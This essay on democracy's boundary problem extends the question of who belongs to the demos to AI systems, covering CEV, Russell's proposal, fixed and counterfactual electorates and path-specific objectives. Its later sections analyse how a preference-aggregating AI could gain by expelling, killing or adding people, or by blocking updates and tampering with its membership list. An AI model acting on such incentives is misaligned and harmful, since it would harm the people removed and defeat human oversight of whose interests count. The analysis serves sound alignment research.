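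Miller disputes the premise that hypothetical threats subject people in the relevant sense. US law forbids anyone anywhere to give material support to terrorists, and Goodin has used such laws to argue that the all-subjected principle would extend the vote across the world. Miller answers that few foreigners know of these laws, and that subjection creates a claim to vote only if it shapes a person's life by opening some options and closing others. Valentini objects to the other premise. If someone insists on entering your flat, the police may keep him out without first giving him a vote on whether he can come in. This example is less damaging than it looks, because Abizadeh and his critics disagree partly about whether citizens own their country in the way a tenant or householder controls a home.

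The principle may also lose its point. Theorists turned to it because it seemed narrower than the all-affected principle, but if every authorised use of force counts, it also includes nearly everyone and no longer picks out a demos for any particular body. Rodin (2025), in *Does Democratic Legitimacy Have a Boundary Problem?*, argues that Abizadeh turns legitimacy into an undesirably open-ended question, and that a state satisfies the democratic standard by reference to its own citizens. This restores the boundary but takes the list of citizens as given, so on its own it offers nothing to people whom a government has just struck off the list.

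### The case for a settled demos

Sarah Song (2012), in *The boundary problem in democratic theory*, asks what a group needs to govern itself democratically. She treats political equality as part of democracy itself, and solidarity as a condition that helps it work. Both suffer if the demos is very large or keeps changing. Song therefore favours the territorial state, which can secure equal rights and connect voters to identifiable representatives.

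Miller reaches a similar position by dividing the boundary problem into three parts. A body's *domain* is where and to whom its decisions apply, its *constituency* is who may take part in making them, and its *scope* is the range of issues it may decide. Oxford City Council can decide about rubbish collection in Oxford but not about health services, and few would call this undemocratic. When the three don't fit together, changing the constituency is only one possible fix. A state whose laws apply to foreigners could give them the vote, or it could stop making such laws and rely on agreements with other states.

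Miller's case for a stable membership depends on what happens over many votes. In a single vote the majority usually wins, so influence is unequal. Over a series of votes, each member can expect to be on the winning side more often than not, unless they belong to a permanent minority, which never wins. Suppose five people vote independently and each is equally likely to choose either side. A member wins whenever at least two of the other four agree with them, which has a probability of 11/16, or about 69%. With 101 members the figure is about 54%.

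Miller wants boundaries drawn around people whose interests overlap enough that the same majority doesn't win every time. Solidarity helps because it leads people to obey laws they voted against and to avoid imposing divisive policies on one another. His argument also shows that getting a vote may be worth little to a small group that joins a hostile electorate. The group can lose every time, and its demands may even harden the majority against it. It might do better with a separate body of its own.

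This argument defends stable boundaries more than it defends the present ones. Miller accepts that a culturally polarised state may have to be divided, and that two units with closely linked interests may have to merge. Goodin goes further in *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, arguing that neighbours once had good reason to share an electorate because most of their dealings were with one another, and that the same reason now supports giving votes to people much further away.

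### Floating demoi

If people get a vote on a decision because it binds them, each decision could have a different electorate. Frederick Whelan saw this difficulty in 1983, and Song makes it central to her case for the state. Theuns calls these shifting electorates "floating" demoi (the plural of demos) and argues that they make self-rule impossible.

If each law applied only to the group that made it, 20 separate laws would create 2<sup>20</sup>, or over a million, combinations that might apply to a person. The police would have to enforce different rules on each passer-by, or each rule would need its own police force. Two people signing a contract would first have to find out which laws they had in common. Citizens would also struggle to hold anyone responsible, because no government would answer to a single public. And some official would have to decide who met the test for each vote,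 which raises the boundary problem again over who appoints the official.

Part of this trouble comes from assuming that a law binds only those who voted on it. The all-subjected principle instead starts with the people a law binds and gives them a vote. A Swedish gambling law could still apply to everyone running a site in Sweden, whichever electorate approved it. The problem of responsibility is harder to avoid. If one electorate sets taxes and another sets spending, neither has to answer for the deficit.

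Goodin and Arrhenius consider dropping the word "only" from the requirement that all and only those subject to a law should vote on it. Anyone subject to some of a state's laws could then vote on all of them, and the state would need only one register of voters. They defend this with Goodin's earlier argument that voters with nothing at stake do no harm. Lagerspetz's doubts about that argument matter here too, as one of Goodin and Arrhenius's own examples shows. In apartheid South Africa, only people who were not Black could vote on laws that governed only Black people. Those voters were not bound by the laws but had strong interests in them.

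Defenders of a global demos answer more directly that if everyone belongs, the membership doesn't change from one decision to the next. There is one electorate and potentially one jurisdiction, and no official has to judge who qualifies. Theuns replies that citizens can't control a government unless it reports, explains and justifies its actions to them, which a world government would find very hard to do for everyone. It could inform only the people each decision concerns, but then somebody would have to decide who they are. This objection applies less to Abizadeh's proposal, which allows a global body to hand most decisions back to smaller ones. A global demos would also be difficult to reshape by moving people around, although births and deaths would still change it.

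### Who decides depends on what they are deciding

Valentini rejects the starting point of both sides. She distinguishes who should make a decision from how they should make it and what the right decision would be. She argues that who should decide depends on the kind of decision and the purpose of the practice it belongs to.

Marc should choose which charity gets his money, because it is his money and the point of a donation is that the donor gives it freely. A university teacher should set the exam for her own course, because that usually produces fair and well-designed exams. Her students are subject to her authority, but giving them a vote on the questions would defeat the purpose of the exam. For a new academic post, a whole department might vote or a small committee might choose, depending on whether the department is united or prone to quarrels. In each case, values such as autonomy,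 fairness or good teaching determine who should decide. Valentini regards democracy as a set of institutions that such values often justify, not as an ultimate value from which we can derive the right electorate.

She tests this on two votes held in 2016. As an Italian living in Britain, she could not vote in the referendum on leaving the European Union. She also could not vote in the US presidential election, which she thought would probably affect her more. She was subject to both countries' laws in the sense that each forbade her to steal on its territory. Yet her exclusion from the referendum seemed to her the greater wrong.

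Valentini gives two reasons why long-term EU residents should have had a vote in the Brexit referendum. The first is that Britain could easily have included them, whereas a US election open to everyone it affects would be unworkable. The second is that they had moved to Britain on the understanding that their rights were secure, and the referendum let others change those terms without them. Many had not applied for British citizenship because they didn't need it. She admits that the second reason is disputable, because member states had always had the right to leave.

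Her approach explains cases that a single principle gets wrong, but it leaves much to judgment, so someone who wants a particular electorate can describe the purpose of a practice in a way that supports that electorate. A more definite idea is that people should have a say when others change the terms on which they live. This idea applies directly to attempts to alter an electorate.

### Expulsion, annexation and legal status

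Suppose a ruler has the support of 45 of a country's 100 adults. Expelling 11 opponents would give the ruler a majority of 45 to 44, and annexing a district with 11 supporters would give a majority of 56 to 55. If only people now living under the law may vote, both new electorates are correct, and the principle requires the ruler to enfranchise the newcomers from the annexed district.

Applying the principle to the expulsion itself would prevent it. The 11 are subject to the order, so they vote on it, and it fails by 55 to 45. But the principle alone wouldn't prevent the annexation. Annexation binds both the people of the district and the existing citizens, and if they all vote together it passes by 56 to 55. Blocking it would take a further rule, such as requiring a separate majority in each population.

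If the expulsion goes ahead anyway, the exiles' claims depend on what "subject" means. Theorists who count people as subject only if they are ruled continuously or indefinitely would drop the exiles from the demos. On Abizadeh's account, the exiles keep a say over the border controls that stop them from returning, but not over the country's other laws.

The principle works better against rulers who withhold legal status. A resident without citizenship still has to obey the law, so the ruler can't remove her claim to a vote by refusing her a passport. But Dahl's exception for transients leaves a gap. If residents may vote after twelve months, a government can issue eleven-month permits and make their holders leave before they apply again. Adding up all the time a person has spent in the country would close this gap, but it would also include some people who come and go by choice.

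A ruler can also choose voters by how it drafts laws. On the narrow reading, a ban on betting sites run by people living in Sweden would give the vote to different people than a ban on sites located in Sweden. The ruler could add a loyal group to the electorate by including a token duty for them in the law, or remove a group of opponents by exempting them from it. The mixed reading prevents this within a country, because all residents get a vote regardless of what the law requires of them.

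### Whom an AI system binds

Most people who use a chatbot or a recommender system are not bound by it in any of these senses. The provider can refuse a request or close an account, but it doesn't threaten force, and users can generally leave. They may have agreed to legally binding terms of service. Goodin and Arrhenius describe a similar case, in which an Australian author signs a contract with a British publisher under the law of England and Wales. She becomes subject to that law for the contract's purposes, but it would be a large step to conclude that she should vote in Britain.

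People judged by an AI system have a stronger claim when a state acts on the judgment. If a child protection agency uses software scores to decide which families to investigate, it can use its legal powers to act on those scores. Bogiatzis-Gibbons (2024) argues that AI systems are political, both inherently and incidentally, and are therefore proper objects of democratic control. The paper also argues that most existing initiatives don't let people decide whether AI should be used at all in a field such as child protection. Under the all-subjected principle, the families the agency can compel have a claim to share in that decision.

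The people bound by the decisions are often not the people whose preferences the system learns. Caseworkers use the software, and if developers train it on caseworkers' ratings, it counts only the preferences of those who exercise the power. Giving the families standing would mean including them when the agency sets the general rules. Each family still wouldn't score its own case, just as a job candidate shouldn't sit on the selection committee.

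It is harder to say whether private decisions bind people. A landlord who rejects an applicant because of her screening score has not ordered her to do anything. But if nearly every landlord in a city uses the same system, a low score may shut her out of most of the housing there. This resembles the life-shaping subjection Miller describes, although he has in mind laws backed by force. If the term is extended to cover the applicant, the size of the effect becomes decisive, as Goodin and Arrhenius would expect, and her claim then rests on the all-affected principle.

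An AI system that could enforce its own decisions would bind people whether or not they had agreed to it. Abizadeh counts physical barriers to movement as coercion, so on this view a system that controlled a city's gates and vehicles would have to give a say to everyone it could confine. Its electorate would grow with its powers of enforcement. But such a system might also get its way without giving orders or using force. A reservoir manager, for example, can cut off a farm's water without ordering or forcing the farmer to do anything. A system that counted only the people it binds could therefore shrink its electorate by replacing its rules with measures like this.

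## The view that the electorate should be fixed in advance

If the electorate is everyone an AI system's decisions affect, or everyone they bind, a powerful system can change its own electorate through what it decides. It would lose that power if someone fixed the list of members before the system acted and never revised it. Writers on very advanced AI often propose a fixed electorate of everyone alive at a certain date.

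### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligent system should aim to do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and "had grown up farther together". Suppose Fred asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond, which is really in box B. Yudkowsky would say that Fred's volition is for box B, because he would ask for it if he knew the facts. The system would extrapolate everyone's wishes in this way and act where they largely agree. A strong and settled wish held by 10% of people might counter a weak and confused one held by 60%.

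The system would start from the wishes of "those billions now in existence", who numbered about six billion when Yudkowsky wrote. He would count all of them because he thinks programmers don't deserve a larger vote than anyone else, and because he wants to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the system's starting rules. To find rules that enemies could accept, he imagines al-Qaeda programmers skilled enough to build a superintelligence and careful enough to fear their own mistakes. They ask themselves what advice they would give an atheist American Jew who was building one. He would ignore advice to count only Muslims, so they would tell him to count everyone. Yudkowsky thinks each side should follow the advice it would give the other.

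In this proposal, the list of living people is only a starting point. Their extrapolated wishes could replace the initial rules, including the rule on membership, so a majority might later decide to count chimpanzees. Yudkowsky considers giving each person's extrapolated wishes separate authority from the outset, but rejects the idea because nobody could then change the arrangement if it proved to be a mistake. Separate individuals would have no way to vote themselves into a collective, though a collective could vote to leave individuals alone.

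Members could also use this power to exclude one another. Yudkowsky admits that if 80% of humanity turned out to be selfish even after extrapolation, they might disenfranchise the other 20%. He refuses to write in a bill of rights to prevent this, because he would expect to get at least three of any ten rights wrong. He instead considers a "Last Judge" who looks at the predicted outcome and can stop the system but can't alter its plans.

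Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a page on a reference site about AI alignment, argues that the list should contain only living humans. Adding other mammals would build in a judgment that might be wrong, and people can still protect animals without it if they would want to on reflection. It would also give influence to creatures whose extrapolated wishes might be appalling. These reasons are weaker against including the dead, whose wishes would probably resemble ours. The page's reasons for excluding them are political. Everyone alive is a simple group for people to agree on, and the dead can't protest or withdraw their support.

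Small children and tribes that have never heard of AI can't protest effectively either. Arbital includes them because they will live in the future the system shapes, their relatives might object, and ignoring powerless living people seems worse than ignoring the dead.

A commenter on the page doubts that the living are such an obvious choice, since other people could argue for counting everyone who has ever lived, including future generations, or weighting people by their current influence. The commenter adds that equal weights are an odd way to prevent conflict, because they would greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator, who would then have less reason to cooperate.

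Arbital does offer the project's contributors a veto over the outcome for humanity as a whole, based on their extrapolated wishes and weighted by how much they contributed. If the outcome were rejected, the system would try again, leaving out any extrapolated wishes that would disregard other people if given unchecked power. The new result would be subject to the same veto. This gives a small group power over everyone else, and anyone who wants a share of it has a reason to join the project early.

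### Russell's proposal

In *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) proposes machines whose only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible. The machines start out uncertain about those preferences and learn about them from human behaviour. Russell writes that a machine could, in principle, keep a separate model of the preferences of each of the billions of people on Earth. Where people's preferences conflict, he provisionally treats everyone equally, as the early utilitarians did.

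In a later reply printed in Gardels's *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell describes a simple version of this, in which a machine maximises the sum of utilities for the whole of humanity. The machine counts everyone, but if an action affects only Americans, the choice will reflect American preferences. People whom a decision doesn't affect have the same utility under every option, so they don't change which option the machine chooses. The result is much like weighting votes by stakes, but nobody has to decide who is affected.

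Russell would not give animals standing. Many people care about animals, so a machine that serves human preferences will give animals some weight. If it also counted the animals' own preferences, it would give them more weight than humans do, which he finds hard to defend. If people come to care more about animals, the machine will weigh them more heavily.

His statement of the principle doesn't specify when the people counted must be alive. They could be those alive when the machine starts, those alive at each decision, or those who will exist in the future that the machine brings about. He describes the possibly vast number of people not yet born as perhaps the most important complication. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) proposes the "will of humanity" as the target for systems that affect every human's future, so that humanity can keep choosing the future it wants. That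 reason doesn't settle when to fix the electorate either, because humanity will come to include people who are not yet alive.

Fixing the electorate as of a certain date would still leave open which version of each member to serve. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, asks whether a machine should help a person's 2022 self, their 2035 self, or some average over time. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares this problem to aggregating the preferences of different people, with the added difficulty that the machine can influence what a person later wants.

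### Ordinary, fixed and counterfactual electorates

Let *a* be the system's action and let *u*<sub>i</sub>(*a*) measure how well the result satisfies person *i*. *N*(*a*) is the set of people who are members after the action, and *N*(0) is the set who were members before it. *N*(*d*) is a counterfactual electorate, the set of people who would have been members if the system had taken a default action *d*, such as doing nothing.

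| Electorate | What the system maximises | Does it gain by driving out very unhappy members? | Does it gain by adding very contented ones? | Does it have a direct reason to serve people who would have joined anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Σ *u*<sub>i</sub>(*a*) over *N*(*a*) | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they still join |
| Fixed | Σ *u*<sub>i</sub>(*a*) over *N*(0) | No | No | No |
| Counterfactual | Σ *u*<sub>i</sub>(*a*) over *N*(*d*) | No | No | Yes |

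In the ordinary objective, the action affects both how satisfied people are and who is on the list. Removing person *i* changes the total by −*u*<sub>i</sub>, so the system gains whenever that person's score is negative. If the system instead maximises the average *ū* of *n* members, removing person *i* changes the average by (*ū* − *u*<sub>i</sub>)/(*n* − 1), so the system gains by removing anyone below the average, even someone who is fairly content. Adding a person with score *v* changes the average by (*v* − *ū*)/(*n* + 1), so the system gains by adding anyone above the average.

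A fixed electorate removes these incentives only if the system gives a suitable score to members who have died or left. If it averages over only the members it can still reach, the incentive to remove people returns. If it scores the dead at zero and unhappy members below zero, it can raise the total by killing the unhappy members. Hibbard's agent avoids this because a future in which someone dies gets the low score that the person would give it now.

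A counterfactual electorate differs from a fixed one when people would have come or gone even if the system did nothing. Suppose a town has 100 residents, and without the system's influence 10 would leave over the next few years and 30 new people would arrive. A fixed electorate contains the original 100, while the counterfactual electorate contains 120, the 90 who would have stayed and the 30 arrivals. Those same 120 people are counted even if the system keeps 20 of the arrivals out or attracts 50 supporters who would not otherwise have come.

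Over longer periods this becomes a problem because, as Tännsjö points out, policies change which people are born. After a few generations, *N*(*a*) and *N*(*d*) would have almost no members in common, and the system would serve people who never exist while ignoring those who do. A designer could instead fix the share of the total that each region or religion would have had by default, but someone would then have to choose which groups to use.

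### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, describe a general method for removing incentives like these. They call a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to specify what it should be like and deliberate attempts to change it can easily cause harm. Their main example is people's preferences, but the membership of an electorate also fits.

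The method uses a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. The system may have an incentive to control a variable *Z* if a chain of arrows runs from its action to *Z* and on to its reward. A path-specific objective discards the part of the reward that comes through this chain. To score an action, the system predicts the action's other effects as usual but gives *Z* the value it would have had under a default action. If *Z* is the list of the electorate's members, the system scores every action using the members there would have been under the default action, a counterfactual electorate.

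Designers can estimate that value by simulating a policy they trust, by applying a rule for how *Z* normally changes, or by leaving *Z* as it is at the moment of decision. The last option fixes the electorate for each decision, but the system redraws it before the next one.

To illustrate the method, Farquhar and colleagues describe an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gives a reward of 1. A short path gives 10, but a person next to a river is blocking it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. The path-specific agent scores its actions as if the person will stay put, so pushing would not raise its score, and it takes the long path. If the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent takes the short path, because its next decision starts from where the person is now. Likewise, if an agent redrew its list of members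 before each decision and accidentally drove away its critics, it would then serve only the remaining members.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method on the simulated news service built by Krueger and colleagues, using ten types of user and ten types of article. They treated users' interests as delicate. They did not protect loyalty, which determines how often each type of user returns, because they thought a service could fairly win loyalty by being good. All three ways of estimating the default slowed the drift in users' interests with little loss of accuracy. As intended, none appreciably changed the drift in loyalty, so the audience could still shift towards some types of user.

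To protect the make-up of the audience, designers would have to treat loyalty as delicate too. The service would then gain nothing by driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict. It would still gain by pleasing the users it would have had by default, but few companies would accept a system that gains nothing by attracting more users.

Even without an incentive to change the membership, a system may change it as a side effect. In the simulation, users' interests drifted even when the recommendations were random, because users became more interested in whatever they saw. Farquhar and colleagues say their approach is safe only if the delicate part of the world is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. An electorate may not be stable. The system may choose a policy because it suits most members, and if that policy also makes life impossible for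 a minority, the minority will leave.

The method also requires a good causal model of the world. Experiments generally can't identify the necessary effects over several time steps, so designers have to rely on simulations or further assumptions.

### Who chooses the default

A counterfactual electorate depends heavily on the default. Suppose an AI system runs a region's hospitals and keeps alive 500 patients who would otherwise die. If the default is for the system to do nothing, those patients are not in *N*(*d*) and the system doesn't count them. If the default is to continue last year's service, it counts them. Farquhar and colleagues require that the default not depend on the system's own choice and recommend basing it on a trustworthy policy. The default in their news simulation was random recommendations, but acting at random would be a terrible default for a hospital system.

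Whoever chooses the default therefore chooses the electorate, and the boundary problem returns. Yudkowsky suggests a partial limit on a similar power. He would let programmers replace starting rules that fail, but he considers it gerrymandering to search through many plausible rules for one that suits them. He allows them about three attempts. Choosing among three options gives them log<sub>2</sub>3, or about 1.6 bits, of influence over the future, compared with 4 bits for sixteen options. A designer could also commit to a default before anyone had worked out which electorate it would produce.

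### People born later

A fixed list soon goes out of date. A list drawn up in May 2004, the date of Yudkowsky's proposal, would leave out everyone now under 22, about a third of humanity. With present lifespans, everyone on it would be dead within about 120 years. Arbital includes small children partly because they will live in the future that the system shapes, and that reason applies equally to a child born the day after the list is drawn up.

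Defenders can reply that people born later don't need standing, because those already alive care about them. Yudkowsky values the trillions or more people who might live in the future, but he thinks at least some of the key decisions rightly belong to the present generation, from whom those people would descend. Russell's argument about animals has a similar structure.

Fixing the electorate in advance protects people born later only as far as existing people care about them. Consider a policy that gives each of 100 living people a benefit of 1 and imposes a loss of 2 on each of 300 people born later. If everyone counted, the policy would produce a net loss of 500. But if each living person cares about a later person's loss a thousandth as much as about their own, each has a net gain of 0.4 and they all approve the policy. If that fraction were a hundredth, they would all reject it.

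A fixed list may also let one generation's morality bind later ones. Yudkowsky asks whether the past should have a veto over the future, and imagines Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. He thinks even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. He relies on extrapolation to correct such views, but we can't check whether people from 1800 would have come to accept interracial marriage after long reflection. Two generations may also want different things without either being mistaken.

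A counterfactual electorate is less open to this objection over the next few decades, because it includes many of the people who would be born anyway. Over longer periods, the problem is that different actions lead to different people being born.

### The results of past killing

An electorate of living people reflects the results of earlier violence. Baum discusses the genocide of Indigenous peoples, who would otherwise presumably make up a much larger share of the world's population, and perhaps a large majority in the Americas. He writes that they tend to place more value on nonhumans and future generations for their own sake. A system that aggregates the values of the living may therefore give both less weight than it would have without the genocide. Unless the system takes account of this history, he argues, it in effect accepts that "might makes right". Fixing the electorate today doesn't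 correct this, and could make Indigenous peoples' reduced share permanent even if their population later recovered.

A rule that counts only the preferences of living people gives no grounds for condemning the killing of people who would otherwise have been counted. According to Baum, condemning it requires either a law against killing that society has already adopted or an ethical theory that doesn't rest on aggregation.

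Arbital's argument about the dead suggests the reply that a system following the extrapolated wishes of the living will give the victims some weight if the living would want that on reflection. But this relies on a population shaped by the killing to correct for it. A designer could instead use a counterfactual electorate, made up of the people who would exist if the genocide had not happened. But almost none of these people exist, so nobody can ask them what they want.

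The nearest substitute is to give extra weight to the survivors' descendants. If a group makes up 5% of the population but would have made up 50%, each member needs a weight of 19 for the group to have half the total. If it would have made up 40%, the weight is about 13, and if 60%, it is 28.5. A moderate change in the historical estimate can therefore more than double each member's weight. Baum notes that the share the group would have had is hard to estimate, partly because imported diseases might have killed many people even if European migrants had meant no harm.

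The designer would also have to decide which of history's killings to correct for, and whether today's descendants can speak for people who might have disagreed with them. These are serious objections to extra weights, but equal weights are not neutral, because they leave the killers' gains in place.

### The danger of an announced date

Fixing the electorate on a set date removes one reason to change the population after that date, but it gives people a reason to change it before then. In Baum's two-country example, the attackers gain because the AI system counts only the survivors. If its builders had already recorded the electorate's members and their values, the attack would not have removed the victims from the count. But if the builders announced that they would draw up the list in a year, the attackers would have a year to act.

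Baum thinks that states would seldom be willing to kill on a large scale to influence an AI system, but that a sufficiently powerful system might give them a strong enough motive. States might also misjudge the consequences. He notes that countries had spent decades considering nuclear war before scientists discovered nuclear winter, which threatens the attacker too.

Yudkowsky proposes counting everyone equally, which reduces one cause of conflict because nobody gains a larger share by building the system first. It does not reduce the incentive to change who is alive, because a group's influence depends largely on its numbers. Each group gains by having more members and fewer rivals alive on the chosen date.

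Fixing the electorate as of a past date, chosen without warning, would give people no time to respond. Governments do something similar when they have a tax rise take effect on the day they announce it. But rivals who expect such a cutoff may act early in case the date has not yet passed. Designers would also need to know who was alive on that date and what those people wanted. An attacker might destroy the records, or kill people before anyone had measured their values, leaving them on the list with no recorded preferences to count.

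### Updating the list

A fixed list of the people whose preferences count leaves out later generations, but updating the list as the population changes gives the system a reason to influence who is in the population. A possible compromise is to update the list by a rule the system can't influence. For example, an independent office could add every child at birth and keep people on the list for a set number of years after they die or leave. In practice, a system powerful enough to affect housing, health care and jobs would still affect how many children are born and to whom, so it is more realistic to remove its incentive to influence births than to stop it from affecting them.

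A system that maximises the satisfaction of *N*(0) may also have a reason to block updates. Suppose its current members want option A and the newcomers want option B. Once enough newcomers register, the system will switch to B, which is worse for its current members. It can therefore do better for them by preventing the newcomers from registering. Yudkowsky describes the general problem that a system maximising a constant objective won't let anyone tamper with it.

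A path-specific objective can deal with this by treating the list as delicate. The system would score each action assuming the list develops as it would by default, so it could not improve its score by blocking an update or influencing births. The office would then update the real list between decisions.

The system's decisions might still drive members away as a side effect. If they drove away 2% of the remaining original members each year, all of them critics, about a third of the original members would be gone after 20 years. A list updated to match the current population would drop them, even though the system never tried to remove anyone. Keeping people on the list long after they leave prevents this, but it also means counting people who left for unrelated reasons.

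Yudkowsky would instead let the extrapolated wishes of existing members decide whom to add. Newcomers would then depend on people whose own shares fall with each admission, from 1% to 0.8% each if a group of 100 admits 25 more. An independent office would not have this conflict of interest, but someone has to appoint its staff, and a system that can't alter the list may still be able to pressure the people who keep it.

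## The view that AI should not take its aims from a count of preferences

An AI system gains from changing the list of those whose preferences are counted only if its score depends on that list. Fixed and counterfactual electorates weaken this dependence but still count preferences. Other writers would take a system's aims from another source, such as an ethical theory or the norms of a social role, or would leave the counting to human institutions.

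### Baum's three tests

Baum argues that a social choice rule provides no way to judge whether an action changes the rule's own inputs for better or worse, and he offers three tests that might provide one. Test A is whether the existing social choice process, such as a country's elected legislature, supports or opposes the action. Test B is whether the action improves or worsens how the process specifies standing, measurement or aggregation. Test C is whether the action is good or bad according to an ethical theory that doesn't rest on social choice.

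The campaign for women's suffrage passes test B if a better rule of standing includes both sexes. Keeping eligible people from voting fails it, because they still have standing but their values aren't measured. Killing the same people is neutral under test B if standing belongs to all living adults, because the dead no longer have standing and the process has still counted everyone it should.

Killing fails test A only where a society has outlawed it through a social choice process. Baum imagines an AI system built in an authoritarian country whose laws don't come from such a process. Killing people there to sway the system passes tests A and B, so only test C can rule it out. He takes this as a reason for AI ethics not to rely on social choice alone.

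A defender of social choice could reply that test B gives this result only because of the rule for who has standing. If everyone alive on some past date had standing, killing members would leave their values uncounted, just as suppression does. But the defender would then need a reason to prefer that rule. The obvious reason is that the other rule rewards murder, and that reason does not come from counting preferences.

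Test A gives little protection against a majority. If 60 of 100 members vote to strip the other 40 of standing, the change passes under the existing process. The tests can also conflict. Before men voted to admit women, test A could have counted against the reform while test B counted in favour of it. Baum doesn't rank the tests, so someone has to decide which one prevails.

### Welfare instead of preferences

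One of Baum's remedies is to give AI systems an ethical framework that isn't based on people's values. His example is a form of utilitarianism that maximises experienced welfare, such as happiness. The number of people who hold a view doesn't matter in itself under this framework. Suppose 100 people each have a welfare of 5, and 40 of them oppose the system's policy. Killing 20 opponents would raise the share who approve from 60% to 75%, but it would cut total welfare from 500 to 400.

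But the total still depends on who exists, so the system can raise it by removing or adding people, just as it can with a sum of preferences. If the resources that support one person at 5 could support ten simpler minds at 1 each, replacing the person with those minds would raise the total by 5.

Baum mentions another route, altering beings' capacity for experience. An operator who doubled the intensity of one group's pleasures and pains would double that group's weight in later decisions. Designers can also pick an ethical theory because it suits them, just as they can pick a rule of standing.

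A welfare-maximising system has no reason to target people for their opinions, but it may have reason to remove unhappy people and create happy ones. Whether this is a fault depends on population ethics. A total utilitarian thinks that adding happy lives makes the world better, so the system would be working as it should. Someone who thinks morality is about making people's lives happier, rather than creating more happy people, would object that this raises the system's welfare score without helping anyone.

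Baum also suggests a hybrid. The system would mainly maximise total experienced utility, and would follow social choice when that didn't significantly reduce the total. This rules out mass killing in most cases, but it offers less protection against less harmful ways of changing who is counted. Suppose total welfare is 500 and the designers treat a loss of up to 5 as insignificant. Telling 20 opponents the wrong voting date might reduce each one's welfare by 0.1, or 2 in all. The hybrid would allow that unless it also had a rule against fraud. If new beings had standing, creating happy ones would both raise the total and add votes.

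Baum expects ordinary governance to handle part of the problem. Police can act against some manipulations, diplomats can try to prevent wars, and journalists can support public debate. Since the few AI social choice systems he found in 2024 were mostly for research, he recommends watching the technology and adding safeguards as it comes into serious use.

### Norms suited to a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues against making anyone's preferences the target of alignment. In its view, people construct preferences from their values and reasons, so preferences are only evidence of what matters to them.

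They first set out a technical argument for aggregation, which rests on a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that each person's preferences, and the AI system's, obey the standard axioms of expected utility theory, and that everyone has the same beliefs. Suppose also that the system prefers *x* to *y* whenever everyone does. Its utility function must then be a weighted sum of theirs:

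*U*(*x*) = *w*<sub>1</sub>*U*<sub>1</sub>(*x*) + *w*<sub>2</sub>*U*<sub>2</sub>(*x*) + … + *w*<sub>n</sub>*U*<sub>n</sub>(*x*)

The weights are fixed, and Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal. The theorem takes the *n* people as given, so it can't help us decide whom to count.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject several of the premises. A person may be unable to rank two options, and then no single utility function represents their preferences. Comparing utility between people requires a moral judgment that utility theory doesn't supply. They also deny that a rational agent must maximise expected utility. Even if these problems were solved, they think working out what best satisfies humanity's combined preferences would be computationally intractable, and relying on a single system to do it would probably be much less efficient than relying on many. They also think no developer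 able to build such a system would have an incentive to make it impartial.

They propose aligning each system with the standards appropriate to its role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A good general-purpose assistant should recognise that it may be wrong about what its user wants, leave hard choices to the user, allow the user's values to develop, and refuse to harm others. They argue that RLHF already works somewhat like this, because raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful rather than say what they want for themselves.

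Such standards can justify going against a majority. In one of their examples, developers ask users whether they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. If the aim is to respect legal and moral claims as well as users' enjoyment, it may be better to give copyright holders a veto. For judgments about harmful content, developers might recruit raters from the groups most likely to suffer the harm, or count only the judgment of the person who objects most strongly.

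The standards should come from negotiation between everyone with a stake in the system. This makes the proposal contractualist, meaning that it bases rules on what people could agree to under fair conditions. People who disagree about what a good life is may still agree on how a car should drive. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour the more demanding version, in which developers must be able to justify the standards to each stakeholder on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject.

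If stakeholders fail to agree, developers could use the norms that people would accept in a hypothetical bargain. Where a system has little effect on outsiders, each party can run its own system. The hard cases are systems that seriously harm outsiders, where disagreement could lead to conflict or exploitation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope the parties would at least negotiate minimal safety standards.

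This approach removes the incentive to change whose preferences are counted, provided the standard doesn't depend on them. A translation system judged by its accuracy gains nothing if the people who dislike it leave. But if raters judge the accuracy, whoever chooses the raters can influence the standard.

Vetoes change which manipulations work. In the example of 60 A-supporters and 40 B-supporters, adding a hundred copies of A-supporters would give A an overwhelming majority, but it wouldn't override a single veto. Removing people becomes more effective, though. Under majority rule, an attacker has to remove 21 A-supporters before B wins, but if only one person's veto blocks B, removing that person is enough. An attacker who wants to block a decision only needs to get one ally recognised as a stakeholder.

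Hypothetical agreement is harder to manipulate by changing who is counted, because designers can ask what people would have accepted even after they have died. A norm that let a system kill its critics would fail, since the critics could reasonably reject it. But designers still have to decide whose agreement to imagine. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise that their proposal needs a community able to endorse the norms, writing that "we had better make sure that a 'we' exists".

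### Leaving the vote to human institutions

Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, argue that language models should stay out of formal democratic decisions. They reviewed projects that used the models to summarise public comments, merge opinions into consensus statements, stand in for voters or run discussions. They assessed these uses against six democratic values:

- *Equality* means that everyone with a say has equal standing.
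- *Authorisation* means that citizens control those who hold power over them.
- *Participation* lets people exercise civic virtue by taking part in politics.
- *Conciliation* helps people with opposed interests to live together.
- *Transformation* means that citizens change their views by dealing with one another.
- *Collective intelligence* means that many people's knowledge improves decisions.

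Lazar and Manuali's main objection is that language models are poorly suited to conciliation, or settling conflicts. A majority vote gives the losers a reason to accept the result, because anyone can see how the votes produced it. A language model that writes a consensus statement applies no explicit rule, and a second run might give a different answer. The losers can't check whether the model was biased or whether an opponent gave it a hidden instruction. Lazar and Manuali think that procedures for settling conflicts must be "fair, simple, secure, transparent and contestable", and that neural networks may never meet this standard. The objection doesn't apply to a computer that only calculates a Borda count, since anyone can repeat the calculation.

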